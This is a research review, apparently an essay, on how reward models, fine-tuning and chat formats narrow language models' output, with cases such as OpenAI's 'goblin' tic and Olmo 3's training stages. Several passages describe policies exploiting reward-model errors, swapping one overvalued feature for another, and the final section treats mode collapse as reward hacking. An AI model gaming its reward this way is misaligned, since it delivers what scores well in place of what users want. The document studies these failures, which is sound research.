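Stiennon and colleagues tested this by asking labellers to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit made a summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the largest reward model tested scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Across all edits, the gap was much smaller, at 84.1% for people and 82.8% for the reward model.

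Longer answers often contain more useful information, so a fair test for length bias has to hold quality constant. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses mathematics questions, whose answers can be padded without becoming wrong. For each question, it compares an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without length bias should score the two correct answers equally, and both above the incorrect one.

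Length is only one of the features researchers have identified. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also lists paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!" A policy can easily add these to almost any answer, so an error in how the reward model scores them can affect answers on every topic.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) provides the best evidence that reward models add preferences of their own. It compared the choices of people and preference models, which include reward models, on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one surface feature. The features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's, so the models tended to favour features that people slightly disliked.

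The evidence is less direct for individual words. ChatGPT is known to overuse "delve", "meticulous" and "intricacies". *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a study that could not explain this overuse by model architecture, tokenisation or training data, and judged it consistent with an origin in RLHF. A follow-up study with a Llama model linked the overuse more directly to learning from human feedback. The cause may still be either errors in the reward model or the labellers' own liking for the words.

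Identifying a tic also requires knowing how often people would use the word. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as an expression that recurs with little connection to what the situation calls for, and recommends comparing model text with human text written for a similar purpose and audience. That comparison is becoming harder because human usage is changing too. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites studies of podcasts and academic talks in which people's use of words such as "delve" rose abruptly after ChatGPT's release.

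### Correcting one error at a time

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that when a reward model overvalues length, penalizing each extra word can lead the policy to exploit another error instead. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a learned reward and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens.

The length penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and gave fewer correct answers to open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so ordinary reward training was not the cause.

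Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as pressure moving from one overvalued feature to another. Another possible cause is that shorter answers leave less room for reasoning and expressions of doubt. A penalty of 4 points per 100 tokens is also very strong at β = 0.02, and a milder one might have had less effect.

Their theoretical argument doesn't depend on this experiment. Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, but the policy trained on it will write different ones. Two corrected reward models can score every answer in the test set identically and still produce different policies, because they score other answers differently. Developers would miss this even with a perfect measure of quality if they applied it only to the test set. To detect the problem, they would have to check several features of the trained policy's own answers at once. Lamparth and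 colleagues reviewed 30 published correction methods and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another problem.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traces a tic in widely used models to a particular reward. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation. OpenAI began checking the model's answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" several times asked OpenAI to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

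The increase did not seem alarming at the time, but the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4. Many of them appeared in responses to users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which added instructions to be playful, enthusiastic about knowledge and not too serious. Nerdy responses made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of other responses.

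The instructions explained some of the playfulness, but OpenAI also suspected that training contributed. Its researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to give higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the data sets they examined.

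Developers had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as creature words became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they also increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instructions. For example, if mentions rose from 1% to 5% of Nerdy answers, they might rise from 0.01% to 0.05% of the other answers. The same parameters produce both kinds of answer, so a habit learned in one setting can appear in another.

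OpenAI also describes how the habit could pass to later models. Developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If those answers mention goblins, the next model learns to mention them too, even in settings where no reward favoured them. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also turned out to be tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

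OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the researchers found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with it. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins.

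Typicality bias probably doesn't explain the goblins, because answers to ordinary questions don't usually mention them. The selection argument fits the case much better, since a reward for playfulness scored one easily repeated way of being playful too highly. Some of that high score may have been deserved, because people who choose a nerdy personality may enjoy an occasional mention of goblins. The clearer error was that the habit spread to answers for people who hadn't chosen that personality.

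The evidence comes from OpenAI's own audit, and outsiders can't check it. OpenAI doesn't say how much mentioning creatures raised the reward, or whether the scorer was trained on human comparisons or given written instructions. It also doesn't report repeating the training without the Nerdy reward, which would have been the most direct test of the cause. The separate effects of the reward and the reused answers are therefore unclear, particularly for GPT-5.5.

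The audit also counted particular words and did not measure overall diversity. Answers that mention goblins could be as varied as other answers in their ideas and structure, so the case is evidence that a tic spread but not that the text narrowed in general. The tic was unusually easy to find because anyone can search for "goblin". If a reward slightly favoured a certain way of building an argument, that habit could spread in the same way, but it would be harder to find because there would be no single word to count.

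## The view that earlier fine-tuning causes most of the narrowing

Developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers before they train it on a learned reward. If those examples are narrow, the model may lose most of its variety during this earlier stage, and anyone who compares the finished chat model with its pretrained version could wrongly blame the reward. An influential early account of mode collapse in language models made this mistake.

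### A collapsed model without RLHF

In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), the pseudonymous researcher janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, compared davinci, a pretrained version of OpenAI's GPT-3, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. When asked "Are bugs real?", davinci gave very different answers each time, while the tuned model almost always wrote that there was no one answer, often with a probability above 99% on each token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while the tuned model strongly favoured 97.

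The post's original title blamed RLHF. Janus later added a correction because several credible sources had reported that OpenAI did not use RLHF on text-davinci-002. OpenAI had trained the model to imitate samples that people had rated highly. Janus had discussed its odd behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and none of them had challenged the assumption that it was trained with RLHF.

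The case shows that a model can collapse without reinforcement learning, but it doesn't rule out human ratings as a cause. Imitating only highly rated samples favours whatever raters like. Suppose a model writes 60% rhyming goldfish poems, 30% free verse and 10% haiku, and raters give top marks to 20%, 15% and 5% of these respectively. The poems that pass are 71% rhyming, 26% free verse and 3% haiku, so a model that imitates them perfectly becomes narrower. Janus still thought that RLHF could cause collapse, too. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, recalled one example in which a policy that the company had accidentally overtrained to write positive text ended every story with a wedding party.

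Some people suggested to janus that the tuned model only needed a higher sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities. At a temperature of 1.4 its answers hardly changed, and at 1.9 they soon turned into gibberish. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises every probability to the power $1/T$, then rescales them to sum to 1. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of about 99%, one sensible alternative has about 1%, and 50,000 nonsense tokens have one hundred-millionth each. At 1.4, the alternative rises to only 3%, while the nonsense tokens together reach 9%. At 1.9, the alternative is at 2% and the nonsense tokens are at 74%.

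### How imitation can reduce variety

In theory, imitation preserves whatever variety the training data contain. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains why it may not in practice. In the paper's example, a model gives four possible tokens probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the training text contains the third. One training step changes the four logits in proportion to −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1. At a learning rate of 1, the third token would rise from 20% to 43%.

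Each fine-tuning update raises the probability of the observed token and lowers that of every other token, including good alternatives. If the training sentence is "I like coffee", the update makes "tea" less likely after "I like". Repeating the same example continues this until the observed token has nearly all the probability.

If the data contain both drinks, each token's logit moves on average by its share in the data minus its current probability, so it stops moving when the two match. But a fine-tuning set often has only one answer per prompt, and developers may train on it several times. The model then has to learn from other prompts how much its answers should vary.

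Li and colleagues designed a loss that stops raising the observed token's probability once that token is the most probable one. They fine-tuned models of 3 billion to 70 billion parameters with a more general version of this method. These models did about as well on downstream tasks as models trained with the standard loss, and gave more varied answers. The standard loss can therefore cause some narrowing beyond any that comes from the examples.

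However, SFT can make answers too varied as well as too uniform, depending on the type of error. In September 2026, Skobelev and colleagues showed that random error in a small training set tends to raise the chance $C$ that two answers to the same prompt match. For example, suppose people split evenly between two answers, while half of the fitted models split 70 to 30 and the other half 30 to 70. The models are right on average, but two answers from the same model match 58% of the time instead of 50%. Other errors can lower $C$, as when a model that started with its probability spread too widely has not yet learned which answers are common.

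Their experiments found both patterns. After Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, was fine-tuned on a little data from the US General Social Survey, its answers matched each other 2.22 times as often as people's did, more often than before the fine-tuning. The four models in the survey tests needed up to about 3,000 examples before all of them were typically within 10% of the human level. In a programming test, two of the four models initially wrote more varied solutions than people did, and two wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning on people's accepted programs moved all four closer to the human level of variety.

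They also prove a limit on how far a model's variety can differ from that of its target:

$$|C(p)-C(q)| \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

Here $p$ is the distribution that the fine-tuning examples come from, and $q$ is the model's. The more closely $q$ matches $p$, the closer their levels of variety must be. This keeps the model's text varied if the examples come from a varied population of people, but a model that closely imitates narrow examples must become narrow.

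### Olmo 3 after each stage

Earlier comparisons of training stages gave mixed results. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony et al., 2024) followed a series of models through supervised and reward-based fine-tuning, measuring how widely each model spread its probability over possible next tokens and how much its finished outputs differed. The two stages affected these measures differently. The measures can diverge because a model that spreads its probability over several options only at the first token may still write two quite different stories.

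*Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that Pass@k on reasoning problems fell quickly during SFT while Pass@1 rose. Later reinforcement learning did not restore Pass@k.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, argue that the stage at which variety disappears depends on the training data as well as the method. They tested Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from every stage. Their 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, included the pretrained model and three lines of descent from it:

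- The three Think models learned to write out their reasoning. SFT used about 2.3 million examples from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 comparisons followed, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty.
- The three Instruct models started from the Think model as it stood after SFT. They had a second round of SFT on about 2.2 million examples without reasoning, drawn from several sources that included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. DPO and the same kind of reinforcement learning followed.
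- The six RL-Zero models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with different rewards or lengths of training.

Each model wrote 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, stories, mathematics, code and questions on which people's values differ. Karouzos and colleagues removed any reasoning before they compared the answers by EAD, SBERT, NLI (except on code) and the Vendi score. The changes in SBERT diversity, in percentage points of the pretrained model's score, averaged over all tasks, were:

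| Models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In the Think models, nearly all the loss of variety came from SFT. In the Instruct models, the first round of SFT removed 62 points and the second restored 24, which gives the net figure of −38. Fine-tuning on different data therefore made a narrow model more varied.

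Karouzos and colleagues think the Instruct data preserved more variety because they came from more sources. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, likewise found that fine-tuning on model-written data from diverse sources reduced the loss of variety. But the Instruct data also differed from the other Olmo data set in leaving out reasoning and adding examples of calls to external functions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of having more sources.

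The pattern also varied by task. When writing stories, the Instruct models lost 49 points at SFT and only 9 at DPO. On news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, they lost 20 at SFT and 53 at DPO. This difference may help explain why Kirk and colleagues found a large drop between SFT and RLHF on summaries but not on general instructions.

### Why the first stage seems to do the most damage

DPO's contribution looks larger when compared with the diversity that remained before it. The Instruct models had 62% of the original diversity before DPO and lost 23 percentage points during it, which is 37% of what they had left. Karouzos and colleagues say the Think models lost much less because SFT had already left little diversity for DPO to remove.

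How much diversity each stage removes depends on which comes first. Suppose a pretrained model writes two rhyming goldfish poems for each one in free verse. SFT multiplies the odds of rhyme by 10, and training on a learned reward multiplies them by 7.4, the effect of a 0.2-point reward advantage for rhyme at β = 0.1. If diversity is the chance that two poems are of different kinds, SFT removes 80% of the original diversity and reward training another 17%. In the reverse order, reward training would remove 73% and SFT 24%, even though each stage would multiply the odds by the same amount as before.

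Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think models gained four points during reinforcement learning because training without a KL penalty let the policy rediscover answers that SFT and DPO had suppressed. The lack of a penalty can't explain the gain by itself, since the Instruct models had the same kind of training and lost five points. They lost 37 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

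Reinforcement learning changed most of the RL-Zero models very little, so the 93% of variety they retained is weaker evidence than it appears. Any training method that hardly changes a model's behaviour will leave most of its variety in place. The RL-Zero models answered 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the pretrained model and 93% for the final Think model. A language model judge preferred their stories to the pretrained model's only about half the time.

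One of the longer runs, which used code rewards, is harder to dismiss. It raised first-attempt success on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, from 1.6% to 66.5%. The SBERT score of all its answers was 0.44, compared with 0.41 for the pretrained model.

### Different words for the same content

Variety in wording often rose as variety in meaning fell. On story prompts, the EAD score for wording rose from 0.23 in the pretrained model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while the SBERT score for meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. By the Vendi score, 16 stories were equivalent to 6.9 distinct ones before post-training and 2.6 after. On GSM8K, however, EAD fell from 0.45 to 0.32.

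Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the trained models use varied phrasing to express nearly the same content. Varied phrasing easily raises EAD because EAD counts runs of up to five tokens. Replacing one word in the middle of a sentence changes all five of the five-word runs that contain it, but may leave the meaning intact.

Another likely reason is that pretrained models often repeat themselves within a single answer. EAD pools the n-grams from all 16 answers, so a story that keeps repeating one sentence lowers the score even if the other stories are completely different. If post-training stops this repetition, EAD rises without the stories becoming any less alike. Changing the sampling settings gives some support to this explanation. With the pretrained model's recommended settings, which include a higher temperature, its EAD on stories rose from 0.23 to 0.36, while its SBERT score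 rose only from 0.54 to 0.59.

The NLI scores are harder to interpret. On questions about contested values, the final Think model's answers still contradicted one another slightly more often than they agreed, but the final Instruct model's did not. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether the Think model's contradictions reflect different points of view or just inconsistency.

The split between wording and meaning doesn't show which stage causes the narrowing. A policy trained toward the target distribution for a learned reward is also expected to lose whole kinds of answer more readily than it repeats one answer word for word. A model could get the same pattern by imitating a teacher that already had it.

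### The effect of the chat format

During SFT, developers usually put each example inside a chat template, a fixed layout with markers for the user's and the model's turns. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested how this template affects the variety of models' output by giving the same models the same instructions with and without it. Since the models' parameters did not change, any difference had to come from the prompt.

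Across five models and nine tasks, answers were more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct completed short stories, removing the template doubled its diversity score on an embedding measure like SBERT, from 0.19 to 0.38. In another test, which requested 1,024 random news items, the items produced with the template were overwhelmingly about science, while the plain request also produced many about sport, health and politics.

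Replacing the markers with meaningless ones helped only a little, as did using the plain words "user" and "assistant" without special markers. With the template, the model's next-token probabilities were also more concentrated early in the answer, which suggests that the direction of the answer was set sooner. The effect doesn't require preference training, since Tülu 3 8B SFT, whose only fine-tuning was SFT, also showed it.

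Janus had noticed something similar in text-davinci-002, which gave a fairly even spread of random numbers when the prompt looked like a Python session. The trained model evidently keeps some of its earlier variety, and the chat format makes it less likely to appear. But some of the extra variety may be undesirable, since a model prompted without that format may continue the user's text instead of answering it.

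Karouzos and colleagues also changed the format by making the Think models answer without reasoning first. They report that this did not recover diversity on any task, and conclude that the narrowing lies in the models' parameters. Their scores support this for most tasks, but not for summaries. Without reasoning, the final Think model's SBERT score on Reddit posts doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the pretrained model's 0.35. The summaries also got worse. The judge preferred only 13% of them to a reference summary, compared with 38% when the model reasoned first.

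### The reply from the reward side

All the Olmo 3 figures are consistent with the view that learned rewards cause narrowing. Karouzos and colleagues describe the reinforcement learning in these models as using verifiable rewards, so the final stage and the RL-Zero models don't test the effect of a learned reward. They also note that no reward covered creative writing, where narrowing is most noticeable.

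DPO was the only stage that trained on preferences, and it removed more than a third of the diversity that the Instruct models still had. DPO is an imperfect substitute for RLHF because the policy doesn't learn from its own answers. Some of the Instruct comparisons were also judged by a GPT model rather than by people.

The final scores also count against the strongest form of the fine-tuning view. After SFT, the Instruct models had 62% of the original diversity and the Think models had 38%, but by the end of training the Instruct models had slightly less than the Think models. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the data affects when and how sharply diversity falls, but not its final level.

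The most important objection is that the teacher models may have passed on narrowing caused by their own reward training. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had both been through post-training, and DeepSeek-R1's included preference reward models. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with RLHF before the Olmo developers used its answers. If reward training leaves a teacher writing rhyming goldfish poems 98% of the time, a student that imitates it perfectly will do the same, and a comparison of the student's training stages will show the loss of variety at SFT. The goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data could spread in the same way.

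The teachers may have become narrow during their own SFT, so the objection doesn't show that reward training was the original cause. A large drop at SFT is therefore compatible with either explanation.

### Separating inherited from fresh narrowing

If $D$ is a diversity score, the total loss during SFT has two parts:

$$D_{\text{pretrained}} - D_{\text{student}} = \underbrace{(D_{\text{pretrained}} - D_{\text{teacher}})}_{\text{inherited}} + \underbrace{(D_{\text{teacher}} - D_{\text{student}})}_{\text{fresh}}$$

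Without training another model, researchers could estimate how much of Olmo 3's narrowing was inherited from its teachers and how much was new. They could sample 16 answers to each prompt from the mixture of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 that supplied the fine-tuning data, then compare their diversity with that of the Think model's answers after SFT. On story prompts, SBERT diversity was 0.54 for the pretrained model and 0.24 for the Think model after SFT. If the teachers' pooled answers scored 0.30, the drop from 0.54 to 0.30 would be inherited and the further drop to 0.24 would be new.

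Testing whether a learned reward caused the inherited part of the narrowing would require a training experiment. Researchers would save a teacher model just before and just after training it on a learned reward, and have both versions answer the same prompts several times. They would then fine-tune three copies of a pretrained model, one on each version's answers and one on several human answers per prompt, keeping the amount and length of text equal.

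If the student of the earlier teacher stayed varied and the student of the later teacher became narrow, reward training would have caused the narrowing, even though it appeared during the students' SFT. If both were equally narrow, the cause would be something before the teacher's reward training. If the third copy also became much narrower than the human answers, the cause would be the imitation loss or how the researchers applied it. Skobelev and colleagues' results suggest that the third copy would stay close to the human level with enough data, though their survey answers were much simpler than stories.

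The researchers could then train all three students on the same learned reward to measure any further loss of diversity. They would need to compare changes in the odds of different kinds of answer as well as in total diversity. Otherwise the student that began with the least variety would seem least affected by the reward.

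## The view that much of the lost diversity was bad text

Comparing training stages can show when diversity falls, but not whether the lost text was useful. For example, if a model sometimes answers a request for a goldfish poem with the footer of a web page, training that stops this lowers measured diversity but serves the person who wanted a poem better.

Greater accuracy can by itself cause a large drop in measured diversity. Suppose a model gets a sum right half the time and otherwise gives a different wrong answer on each attempt. Two of its answers match 25% of the time. If training raises its accuracy to 95%, they match about 90% of the time, even though the model has lost only wrong answers.

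The Olmo 3 models improved considerably as their output narrowed. Karouzos and colleagues found that the pretrained model satisfied 45% of the prompts in IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, while the final Think model satisfied 79%. A language model judge chose the final Think and Instruct models' stories over the pretrained model's in 97% of comparisons, although the pretrained model's stories were much more varied.

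### Counting only the good answers

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that diversity has little practical value without quality, since random tokens are extremely diverse and useless. Their measure, effective semantic diversity, counts different meanings only among answers that pass a quality bar. For $K$ answers $y_1,\dots,y_K$ to one prompt, it is

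$$\frac{\big|\{S(y_k) : V(y_k)=1\}\big|}{K}$$

where $V(y_k)$ is 1 if the answer passes the bar and $S(y_k)$ is its meaning.

Suppose a model answers the goldfish request ten times before training and ten times after. Before training, it writes two good poems on different themes and eight answers that are each broken in a different way. After training, all ten answers are good poems: four about circling the bowl, three about memory, two about a fairground prize and one about death.

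| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Different answers, good or bad | 10 | 4 |
| Different good poems | 2 | 4 |
| Effective semantic diversity | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Chance that two good poems differ | 100% | 78% |

Total diversity has fallen, but the reader can choose from twice as many kinds of good poem. The last row shows that the good poems have still become more alike.

Shypula and colleagues found the same combination in computer programs. They took 108 competitive programming problems and removed the task, leaving a description of the input, an example and an empty function, so a model could write any program that accepted the input. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program passed if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input, and two programs counted as having the same meaning if all their outputs matched. These criteria let the researchers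 avoid using a language model as the judge.

One study compared pretrained Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models with versions trained with SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning. The preference-trained models wrote programs that were less varied than the SFT models' in wording, structure and embeddings, but their effective semantic diversity was 0.77 standard deviations higher. The advantage was clear for models trained with reinforcement learning. For models that had stopped at DPO, it was smaller and could have been due to chance. Among valid programs alone, the preference-trained models repeated themselves more than the SFT models did, but their effective semantic diversity was higher overall because more of their programs worked.

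Even a function that returned its input unchanged would pass the test, so the result concerns variety among programs that run, whether or not they are useful.

### Why stories are harder to score

Shypula and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini rate, from 0 to 1, the quality of stories written for 100 prompts and the similarity of pairs of stories. They scored each pair by multiplying the two quality ratings together and then by one minus the similarity. They report that preference-trained models scored higher than SFT models here too, but the scores they list for individual models give little support for this.

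For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, averaged over three ways of writing the prompt, quality rose from 57% after SFT to 89% after all the training stages. Variety, not adjusted for quality, fell from 59% to 28%. The two changes nearly cancelled out, so effective diversity fell only from 19.4% to 18.8%. Meta's own Llama 3.1 Instruct models scored lower than the pretrained models they came from.

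The quality threshold for stories also depends on the judge, whereas a program that crashes is a failure under any judge. If the judge gives familiar text higher ratings, as a reward model does, it will rate an unusual story low, and the measure will count the loss of that story as an improvement.

Effective diversity also depends on how many answers the user can draw. In the goldfish example, 50 requests to the untrained model would yield about ten good poems, possibly all different. If the trained model can write on only four themes, it will never produce more than four, however many requests the user makes. The trained model will still be better for a user who reads only the first few answers. But a user who can easily draw many answers and discard the failures may therefore do better with the untrained model, much as Pass@k can favour an untrained model when $k$ is large.

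### How much narrowing remains among correct answers

Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on six tests with checkable answers. They measured SBERT diversity among all 16 answers to a prompt, $D_a$, and among only the correct ones, $D_c$. The share of the fall that persists among correct answers is

$$\frac{D_c^{\text{pretrained}} - D_c^{\text{trained}}}{D_a^{\text{pretrained}} - D_a^{\text{trained}}}$$

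If training removed only errors, diversity among correct answers would barely fall. On IFEval, the pretrained model's diversity score was 0.349 for all answers and 0.333 for correct ones, while the final Think model's scores were 0.196 and 0.187. The score fell by 0.153 for all answers and by 0.146 for correct ones, so by this calculation about 95% of the narrowing did not come from removing errors.

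The shares that Karouzos and colleagues state differ somewhat from those implied by the average scores in their appendix:

| Test | Stated share | Share from average scores |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 83% | 91–95% |
| Three mathematics tests | 57–64% | 60–71% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 38% | 62–65% |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | under 10% | about 10% |

The right-hand column compares the pretrained model with the final Think and Instruct models, except on HumanEval, where it uses only the Instruct model. Small differences could come from how the researchers averaged their results, but the gap for MBPP is too large to ignore. The stated 38% is close to the share of the fall that disappeared along with the errors, so the paper may have reported that share by mistake.

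A separate comparison of program structure also suggests substantial narrowing on MBPP. Karouzos and colleagues took the syntax tree of each correct program, which shows how its parts fit together, split it into small pieces, and measured how few pieces two programs shared. On a scale where 1 means no overlap, the pretrained model scored 0.93, the Instruct model 0.69 and the Think model 0.59.

HumanEval gives the view its best support, but the pretrained model solved only 23 of the 164 problems in 16 attempts. Its diversity among correct answers comes from those problems, which were probably the easiest. The other tests have the same weakness to a lesser degree, because a problem counts towards $D_c$ only if the model solved it at least twice. If easy problems allow fewer approaches, the calculation understates how varied the pretrained model's correct answers could be, and therefore how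 much training narrowed them.

Removing errors therefore explains most of the measured loss on one test, about a third on several others and little on IFEval. These tests have checkable answers, so they can't show how much of the variety lost from stories or advice was worth keeping.

### Lost, or absent by default

A model that usually gives the same kind of answer may still be able to give others on request. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, distinguish two changes. In default collapse, a model's answers to neutral prompts concentrate on one perspective. In steerability loss, the model also becomes worse at adopting another perspective when asked. A model could recommend a recipe with meat by default and still switch reliably when told the user is vegan.

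They trained models on everyday decisions that pit one cultural value against another, such as individual choice against a group's interests. The decisions covered six pairs of values, and each training run favoured one side. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They then tested each model on new questions, including some about work and family, two areas they had left out of training.

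Under SFT, the models chose the favoured side on nearly all the new questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Instructions could steer them to either side at first, but less reliably as training went on. With RLHF and DPO, a weaker KL penalty also made the models harder to steer. Steerability declined later when the models answered in their own words, and some that no longer picked the opposing option from a list could still argue for it.

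Dierking and colleagues also asked the models which of two answers expressed a given value. In most cases where steering failed, the model could no longer identify the right answer. They then took Llama 3.1 models that they could hardly steer and trained them only to identify which answer matched which value. After a few updates, both recognition and steerability exceeded 90%, while the models mostly kept their trained default.

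The quick recovery suggests that training had made the other perspective hard to elicit but had not erased it. However, the recognition questions used nearly the same wording as the steering instructions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with that wording. The original training was also more one-sided than a commercial model's usually is, because every example in the main runs favoured the same value. The experiment shows that strong training pressure can make a model hard to steer away from a narrow default, but not how often this happens in widely used models.

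### Describing a spread without sampling from it

A model that represents the right variety of answers may still fail to produce it when giving one answer at a time. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. In 200 separate calls, it always answered A. When they swapped the percentages, it answered only B. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single call, it gave 70% and 30%.

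As with text-davinci-002, raising the temperature would not have helped much. For some targets, a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, but the interface allowed at most 2.

These artificial targets are easy to describe because the request has to specify them, so a test with real opinion surveys is more informative. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 survey questions and 100 personas, each defined by race, sex, age, education, income and party. They compared the pooled answers with the real results by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares giving each answer. If 60% of people agree with a statement and 40% disagree, a model that always answers "agree" has a distance of 0.4.

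The pooled persona answers had an average distance of 0.46 from the survey results. The answer to a single request for the distribution of public opinion, with no personas, was closer, at 0.22. In a further test, 57% of the persona-question pairs produced the same answer in all 50 calls. Each persona stands for many people who share six characteristics and still disagree, so its answers should vary, even though one person might well answer this consistently.

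The distance between a requested distribution and the model's samples grew during post-training. For OLMo 2, an earlier model family than Olmo 3, it averaged 0.24 after pretraining, 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The pretrained model already sampled poorly, and post-training made it worse. Extra training on code without instructions did not increase the distance for a Qwen model.

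These results explain why asking for a list can recover variety, as in Verbalized Sampling. But a list helps only the user who asks for one. If a thousand people each ask for one goldfish poem, they can still all get much the same poem, even though the model can describe a wide range of them.

### When narrowing is wanted

A model's answers should agree when a question has one right answer. Everyone who asks for the sum of the primes below 20 should get 77. Variety in the working can still be useful, particularly when the model is unreliable and a user can compare several attempts.

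Karouzos and colleagues compared two Olmo 3 models that each answered about 49% of algebra problems correctly. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy by 15 points for the model with more varied correct solutions and by 7 points for the other. The varied solutions may not have caused the difference directly, since this method counts only final answers. It works best when the wrong answers differ from one another, and a model whose outputs vary more may also give more varied wrong answers.

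A request for a story has no single correct answer, so when a model's writing narrows, readers as a group get fewer kinds of story, even if each reader likes the one they get.

Good advice depends on facts about the person asking. A narrow default does little harm if the user supplies those facts and the model responds to them. It does more harm when the user doesn't know that other options exist, or when training has also made the model hard to steer. On contested questions, a narrowed model can present one side of a reasonable disagreement as the only answer. The final Think model kept 22% of the pretrained model's semantic diversity on PRISM, a test with questions about people's values, though this score doesn't show which viewpoints disappeared.

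Because the cost varies by task, Dierking and colleagues propose an objective that preserves variety only where developers want it. For each such prompt, the developers choose a target mix of perspectives, $q(s)$. If ordinary RLHF would express perspective $s$ with probability $p(s)$, the best policy under the new objective expresses it with probability proportional to

$$p(s)^{1-\alpha}\,q(s)^{\alpha}$$

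where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the pull of the target. If RLHF would make 98% of goldfish poems rhyme and the target is 60%, then $\alpha = 0.5$ gives about 90%. Among the rhyming poems, the relative probabilities stay as RLHF would have set them, so bad rhyming poems remain rare.

In two preliminary experiments, a practical version of this method let a reward push the model toward one side of one pair of values, while the model's answers on another pair moved closer to a chosen mix. The method relies on language models to decide which prompts call for variety and which perspective each answer expresses, so their mistakes could distort the mix. Someone also has to choose the target mix, and a 60/40 split that suits poems may be a poor choice for medical advice.

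## Whether diversity loss and reward hacking are the same failure

Some researchers treat a loss of variety as a form of reward hacking, while others classify the two separately. Much of the disagreement is about whether to judge quality across all of a model's answers or one answer at a time. A model that answers every request for a goldfish poem with the same good poem fails by the first standard but not by the second.

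### Competing definitions

In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) call mode collapse a "clear symptom of reward hacking". In their training method, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the model then learns to imitate that answer under a KL penalty. When they trained LLaMA-7B without the penalty, it earned the highest rewards but gave very similar answers. With a penalty coefficient of 0.35, its rewards were slightly lower and its answers stayed about as varied as the original model's.

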